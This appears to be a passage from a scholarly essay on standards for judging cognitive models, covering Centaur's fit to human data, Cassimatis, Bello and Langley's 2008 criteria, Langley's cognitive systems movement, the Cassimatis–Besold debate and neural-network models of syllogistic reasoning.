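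Oh and Gobet compared eight models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models' scores lay within 0.028 of each other on experiments like those in the training data, but ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on eighteen unfamiliar experiments, where larger models generally did better. Fit on familiar tasks is therefore a very poor guide to ability, as the 2008 paper would suggest, though fit on unfamiliar tasks may be a somewhat better one.

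Making a model more capable can also worsen its fit to human data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz and many collaborators studied the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Using a dataset covering 208,021 participants, they found that this training makes models match people less well.

A model can also predict people's choices well without making similar ones itself. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play three games on its own and found its behaviour similar to people's. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a learning task in which Centaur predicted people's choices well but behaved quite differently from them when left to choose. Centaur was also tested on a card-sorting task outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. It was less accurate than people and kept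 following old rules for longer.

### What Centaur's fit shows

Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did worse than with the original instructions but still beat the specialised models in all four experiments. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

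That conclusion now looks too strong. Oh and Gobet removed different parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much worse their own smaller models became. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss. Hiding the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received accounted for 75.7% and left the models worse than chance. Models of this kind evidently use the details of the task, even if they make little use of the instructions.

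Da Pelo and colleagues object that even an excellent fit wouldn't show that Centaur thinks as people do. Their framework, LAPITHS, scores a model from 0 to 1 on how far its mechanisms agree with theories of human thought, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how closely its performance matches people's. For the two-step task, they listed four features of human thinking: learning step by step from feedback, working out where a first choice is likely to lead, remembering that choice until the outcome, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with remembering the choice. It scored 0.17 for mechanisms, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for performance. Mechanisms count for half of the total and the others for a quarter each, so

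0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.17 illustrates the objection well, but the scores depend heavily on how Da Pelo and colleagues set them up. Half of the generality score is for sensing and movement, which a text-only model can't do. They also judged the mechanisms from Centaur's design, without searching the trained network for something that serves the same function as human planning.

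Da Pelo and colleagues' other test is weaker, and does little to show that Centaur's fit is easy to reproduce. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the rewards in the two-step task and obtained scores between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But that information included the rewards available on the current trial, which people don't know when they choose. Without it, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that comes from guessing between two options. They also estimated the models' probabilities by repeated sampling, while Centaur's came directly from the model, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like.

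Centaur also resembles the scheduling assistant in not always performing as people do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. This would be a minor fault in the scheduling assistant, which is valued for what it can do, but it matters more for Centaur because its developers present it as a model of human behaviour.

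Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, describe a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step, and turning it into a unified theory as the next. They illustrate how Centaur can help with an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a simple model, which did worse than Centaur on the Akaike criterion, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better).

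The developers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model missed. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the developers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and the model was still easy to understand. Binz, Rmus and colleagues later automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025).

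This is a good use of fit, and the 2006 argument allows it. Many simple programs can choose between two rated products, so the data can help show which one works most like a person. Oh and Gobet likewise see such models as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory has left to explain. They don't regard the models as theories of cognition.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, offer five guidelines for judging large pretrained models as explanations of human thought:

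- Test the contrasts that separate rival theories, since a model can fit well on average and still fail on these.
- Preserve those contrasts when turning a human experiment into something a model can process.
- Try several ways of relating the model's output to human measures, for example treating either a low-probability word or a long chain of reasoning as the counterpart of a slow response.
- Compare the model with other models and with altered versions of itself.
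- Treat a good match as the start of an investigation into mechanisms.

Shah and colleagues call close fit "necessary but not sufficient" for an adequate explanation. Cassimatis could accept this for a finished theory, but he would deny that every useful step towards one has to fit the data. The last two guidelines also suggest how to meet his second condition. Researchers can disable part of a capable model and see whether its human-like pattern of successes and errors disappears. This would show which of the model's mechanisms produce that pattern, but they would still need separate evidence that people use the same mechanisms.

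## The cognitive systems movement and the paper's later use

After the 2008 paper, Langley took a similar complaint to AI researchers. In autumn 2011 he organised a symposium called Advances in Cognitive Systems, one of the yearly meetings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The symposium gave rise to the cognitive systems movement, whose members pursue AI's original aim of reproducing the full range of human mental abilities.

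### The 2011 symposium and the new journal

Langley (2012) wrote in *Reports of the AAAI 2011 Fall Symposia* that AI's founders had wanted to explain intelligence in computational terms and to reproduce all of it in machines. He thought many researchers had since forgotten or abandoned these goals, despite impressive advances. The symposium received 50 submissions and drew more than 75 participants, which he took as a sign of substantial interest.

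One participant described the meeting in *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, a blog post from EIS, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In his opening talk, Langley gave four reasons why AI had gone astray: faster computers with more storage let "dumb methods" work on limited problems, quantitative measures encouraged small improvements on well-established problems, researchers suffered from "theorem envy", and narrow products succeeded commercially. His complaint about measures resembles what Cassimatis said about fit in 2006. Both men thought an easily measured target had drawn researchers away from a harder and more important problem.

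Langley's report names five ways in which this work differs from mainstream AI. The participant's notes on his talk give them as follows:

- High-level cognition, such as reasoning in several steps.
- Structured representations, which record how things are related (for example, that a cup is on a table).
- A systems perspective, which means building complete systems and studying how their parts work together.
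- Influence from what is known about human cognition.
- Exploratory research.

Langley developed the case in an essay, *The Cognitive Systems Paradigm* (2012). Nirenburg and Clark (2017), in *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, list nearly the same five interests shared within the movement as the talk did, but with heuristics in place of exploratory research. Heuristics are rules of thumb that often find a good answer without guaranteeing one.

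In the essay's opening passage, which appears in a mailing-list message by Raggett (2021), Langley dated the change to the 1980s and 1990s, when AI began to split into specialised subfields with more limited aims. He wrote that most recent research had produced "impressive but narrow idiot savants". He thought the researchers who still wanted to understand the mind needed a new name, since mainstream AI had largely given up trying. He chose "cognitive systems", which Brachman and Lemnios had promoted in 2002 at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

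The essay appeared in the first volume of a new journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, which opened with a two-page editorial, *A new journal for cognitive systems* (2012). The symposium also became a regular conference. In the call for the twelfth conference, *Advances in Cognitive Systems 2025*, MacLellan (2025) tells authors that comparisons with earlier systems and benchmarks are welcome but not required, particularly for new capabilities with nothing comparable to measure them against.

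This policy protects exploratory work from the pressure Langley described, but it leaves open how to tell whether a new system is an advance. People at the 2011 meeting had already raised this problem. The participant from Santa Cruz thought that neither standard problem sets nor demonstrations on new problems were still enough to evaluate complete systems. The participant planned to test EISBot, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, against people, which would measure its ability directly, though only in one game.

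### How the movement's aims compare with the three criteria

Ability is central to both. Langley ended his essay with a call, which Raggett quotes, for demonstrations of "flexible, high-level cognition in less constrained settings" that combine inference, problem solving and language. Cassimatis, Bello and Langley had named much the same activities in 2008 when they described higher-order cognition.

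The movement matches the 2008 paper just as closely on breadth. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, warned that studying each part of intelligence alone might produce programs that outperform people in narrow areas, but not complete agents with a human breadth of abilities. The movement also wants these abilities to work together in one system, which the 2008 definition of breadth leaves open. A model could reason well about many kinds of situations but be unable to use its conclusions in a conversation.

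The two differ most on parsimony, which limits how many mechanisms a system has and is not among the five features. A researcher could satisfy all five with a system of a hundred mechanisms. The preference for structured representations, for example, restricts the kind of mechanisms a system has but not their number.

Something like parsimony does come up in the movement's work on cognitive architectures. Randy Jones, who described at the 2011 symposium how the Soar architecture was used in simulated air combat, said that anyone who adds a component to an architecture needs problems that require it. In his 2017 survey, Langley asked whether abilities that architectures lacked would need new mechanisms or only new knowledge. In one of his examples, a short story, John wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. To see this as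 a threat, a reader has to infer what John believes and what his boss wants to hide. Langley thought that traditional architectures could represent all of this but would have trouble reasoning about it, because their rules apply only when every condition is met and the story leaves much unsaid. He suggested that they might need some form of partial matching. By the 2008 standard, that addition would make a model less parsimonious, but a modeller could justify it by showing that it helped with many other tasks as well.

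The 2008 paper and the movement also differ in what they try to explain. The 2008 criteria are for models of human thought. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, says that researchers in the movement prefer to reproduce the processes people use, as well as results of human quality, as far as their tools allow. But in the announcement for the thirteenth Advances in Cognitive Systems conference, scheduled for Edinburgh in October 2026, "cognitive" covers any program or machine that can think or reason, even one that works quite differently from a person. Langley's 2017 survey likewise leaves out fitting reaction times and error rates, as a topic mainly of interest to psychologists. That is reasonable for someone building an intelligent agent, but a cognitive modeller who left it out for good could not meet Cassimatis's second condition of 2006, that a model's mechanisms, or at least its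 behaviour, should reflect what happens in people.

The success of large language models counts against the movement's methods more than against the 2008 criteria. In 2017, Langley thought that better statistical learning was unlikely to extend the "coverage and ability" of architectures, because people share this kind of learning with rats, pigeons and insects. Nirenburg thought that the quality of systems built without a store of explicit knowledge was limited. He quoted Gary Marcus's 2015 remark that no AI system could work out how to pass an eighth-grade science exam or write an essay good enough for a first-year college course. Language models, which learn statistically from text, now do both. Researchers can recognize this success using the criteria of ability and breadth, which don't specify how a model has to work, but a commitment to structured representations would have steered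 them away from it.

The clearest link between the 2008 paper and the movement is that Cassimatis, Bello and Langley all took part in it. Langley organised the symposium, and researchr, an online index of publications, lists a symposium paper that Cassimatis co-wrote on "worlds" as a way of unifying knowledge representation. Bello and Will Bridewell contributed an article on agency to the 2017 collection that Nirenburg and Clark edited.

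Evidence that the paper itself shaped the movement is much weaker. Langley thanks Bello in his 2017 survey but does not cite their joint paper. He traces the movement's origins to the early days of AI and credits its name to work from 2002. The paper and the movement most likely resemble each other because the same people held the same views before, during and after 2008.

Resemblance is poor evidence of influence, because other researchers have drawn similar standards from other sources. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) scores models from 0 to 1 for generality, the breadth of mental functions they can simulate. It takes the idea that more general models explain more from Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid of 2021, and its list of functions draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities.

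### Cassimatis and Besold on scientific standards

In 2006 Cassimatis had asked for special standards and methods in addition to those that cognitive scientists already used. He went further in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be an Extraordinary Science* (2012), in the first volume of the movement's journal, arguing that ordinary scientific standards are often irrelevant to human-level AI and can even hinder it. Tarek Besold, then at the University of Osnabrück, took the opposite view in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be a Science* (2013). He set out Cassimatis's criticisms and answered them, but did not address the principles that Cassimatis proposed for research on human-level AI.

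Cassimatis began by arguing that human-level AI has more concrete and much more ambitious goals than other sciences, and that its early researchers had not worked like normal scientists. His example was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about a simulated world of blocks. According to Besold's account of the argument, early systems of this kind came without the experiments or formal proofs that a research report would now need.

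Besold thought the comparison of ambitions was a matter of taste, since physicists can also claim an ambitious goal. He pointed out that Winograd's dissertation does compare SHRDLU with other parsers and programs, and includes some rudimentary performance figures. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had also collected many reports from people describing their own thinking, and analysed them systematically as a basis for their General Problem Solver. These examples show that early AI was more scientific than Cassimatis suggested, but they don't show that the programs were important because of the measurements, which matters more for his argument.

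Cassimatis next objected to the value researchers place on proving a method correct or optimal, and to the related demands for processing power and speed. He appealed to Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people with limited time and knowledge settle for decisions that are good enough. If people rarely reason optimally, optimality is the wrong test for a machine meant to think as well as they do.

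Besold agreed that people fall short of logic, probability theory and game theory, but argued that researchers should choose different norms and keep measuring. Researchers were already working on accounts of rationality that fit people better. He also recommended psychometric AI, which requires a program to do very well on every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated, and calls it intelligent if it does. Actual human performance then becomes the standard, which Besold thought avoided Cassimatis's objection. He added that Cassimatis had close ties to this kind of research.

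Cassimatis's remaining objections were that psychologists and neuroscientists tend to study isolated capacities, which may not be the ones that matter most for explaining intelligence, and that they average over many people and so lose sight of how any one person thinks in a particular context. Besold accepted both observations but not the conclusion. He argued that an average also describes one possible person, and that researchers can turn it into a prediction about an individual by adding that person's circumstances.

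This is the weakest of his replies. If half of a group solves a puzzle by a method that takes two seconds and the other half by one that takes six, the average is four seconds, but nobody takes four seconds. A model that did might use a method that no one uses. Adding context helps only if the researcher already knows there are two methods.

Besold was answering the 2012 paper and does not cite the 2008 one, to which his criticism applies much less. In the 2008 paper, Cassimatis, Bello and Langley proposed their own criteria, recommended that researchers measure a model's ability, and accepted that fit is useful for some purposes. Besold's view that the fault lies in the choice of norms is close to their position.

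His demand for specific, quantitative milestones challenges them more, because naming a criterion doesn't provide a way to measure it. Psychometric tests would supply a scale for ability, and a large enough set of them would cover some breadth. But psychologists validated these tests on people, and a person who scores high on one kind of problem tends to be good at others. This may not be true of a program. Lovett and Forbus's model matches adults on Raven's matrices, but it can't hold a conversation, as nearly all of those adults can. Passing every test also wouldn't show how many mechanisms a program used, so parsimony would still need a separate measure.

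### Citations by later modellers

*Model Validation, Comparison, and Selection* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook edited by Ron Sun, does not cite the 2008 paper by Cassimatis, Bello and Langley. The chapter covers parameter estimation, goodness of fit, cross-validation and the problem of one model mimicking another. Its reference list includes four other pieces from the 2008 special issue: the editors' introduction, the survey by Shiffrin and colleagues, Pitt and colleagues on flexibility, and Weaver on ACT-R. Since the chapter evidently reflects a good knowledge of the issue, the omission suggests that the three criteria were not considered essential to the subject as the chapter defines it. It doesn't show that they were rejected.

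More recently, Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained small neural networks to predict how people answer syllogisms, and cited the 2008 paper for the view that models should be judged on breadth and parsimony as well as fit.

A syllogism has two premises, such as "All the artists are bakers" and "Some of the bakers are cyclists", and the task is to say what follows about artists and cyclists. Nothing does here, although "Some of the artists are cyclists" is tempting. Each premise can take one of four forms (all, some, none, some are not), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 syllogisms. There are nine possible responses, because people can use any of the four forms in either direction, from artists to cyclists or the reverse, or say that there is no valid conclusion. The networks had to predict what share of people gave each response to each syllogism,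 using data that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird had assembled in 2012.

Anthony compared a direct network, which maps the premises to the nine responses, with a model that has two separate pathways. The "intuition" pathway is deliberately weak. The "deliberation" pathway has five internal states and a gate that sets the weight of each one. Anthony repeatedly trained the networks on about four fifths of the syllogisms and tested them on the rest, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

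| Network | Adjustable parameters | Correlation on unseen syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct network | 2,505 | 0.71 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 |

The deliberation pathway reliably outperformed the intuition pathway (p = 0.01), but its lead over the direct network was not statistically reliable (p = 0.19). It beat the direct network in four of the five rounds of testing and lost the other, 0.73 to 0.85. With so few rounds, one loss of that size leaves the comparison unsettled, and Anthony treats the direct network as a serious competitor.

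The two-pathway model has 635 parameters, about a quarter as many as the direct network. In Dubova and colleagues' terms, this is parsimony by constraints. By the 2008 criterion, which counts mechanisms, it may well be less parsimonious, because it has two pathways, five states and a gate, while the direct network has a single hidden layer. In one version that Anthony examined closely, removing one of the five states cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, but removing another made almost no difference, so that version had at least one part it hardly needed.

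Anthony's summary of the 2008 paper leaves out ability, and the experiment does not measure it. The networks learned to reproduce people's answers, including their mistakes, so a program that solved all 64 syllogisms correctly would lose marks, as Model B did. Every score in the table measures fit to people's answers. Testing on unseen syllogisms makes that fit more convincing but does not test breadth. Anthony acknowledges that syllogisms are a narrow domain and that broader claims about reasoning would require the model to transfer to other tasks.
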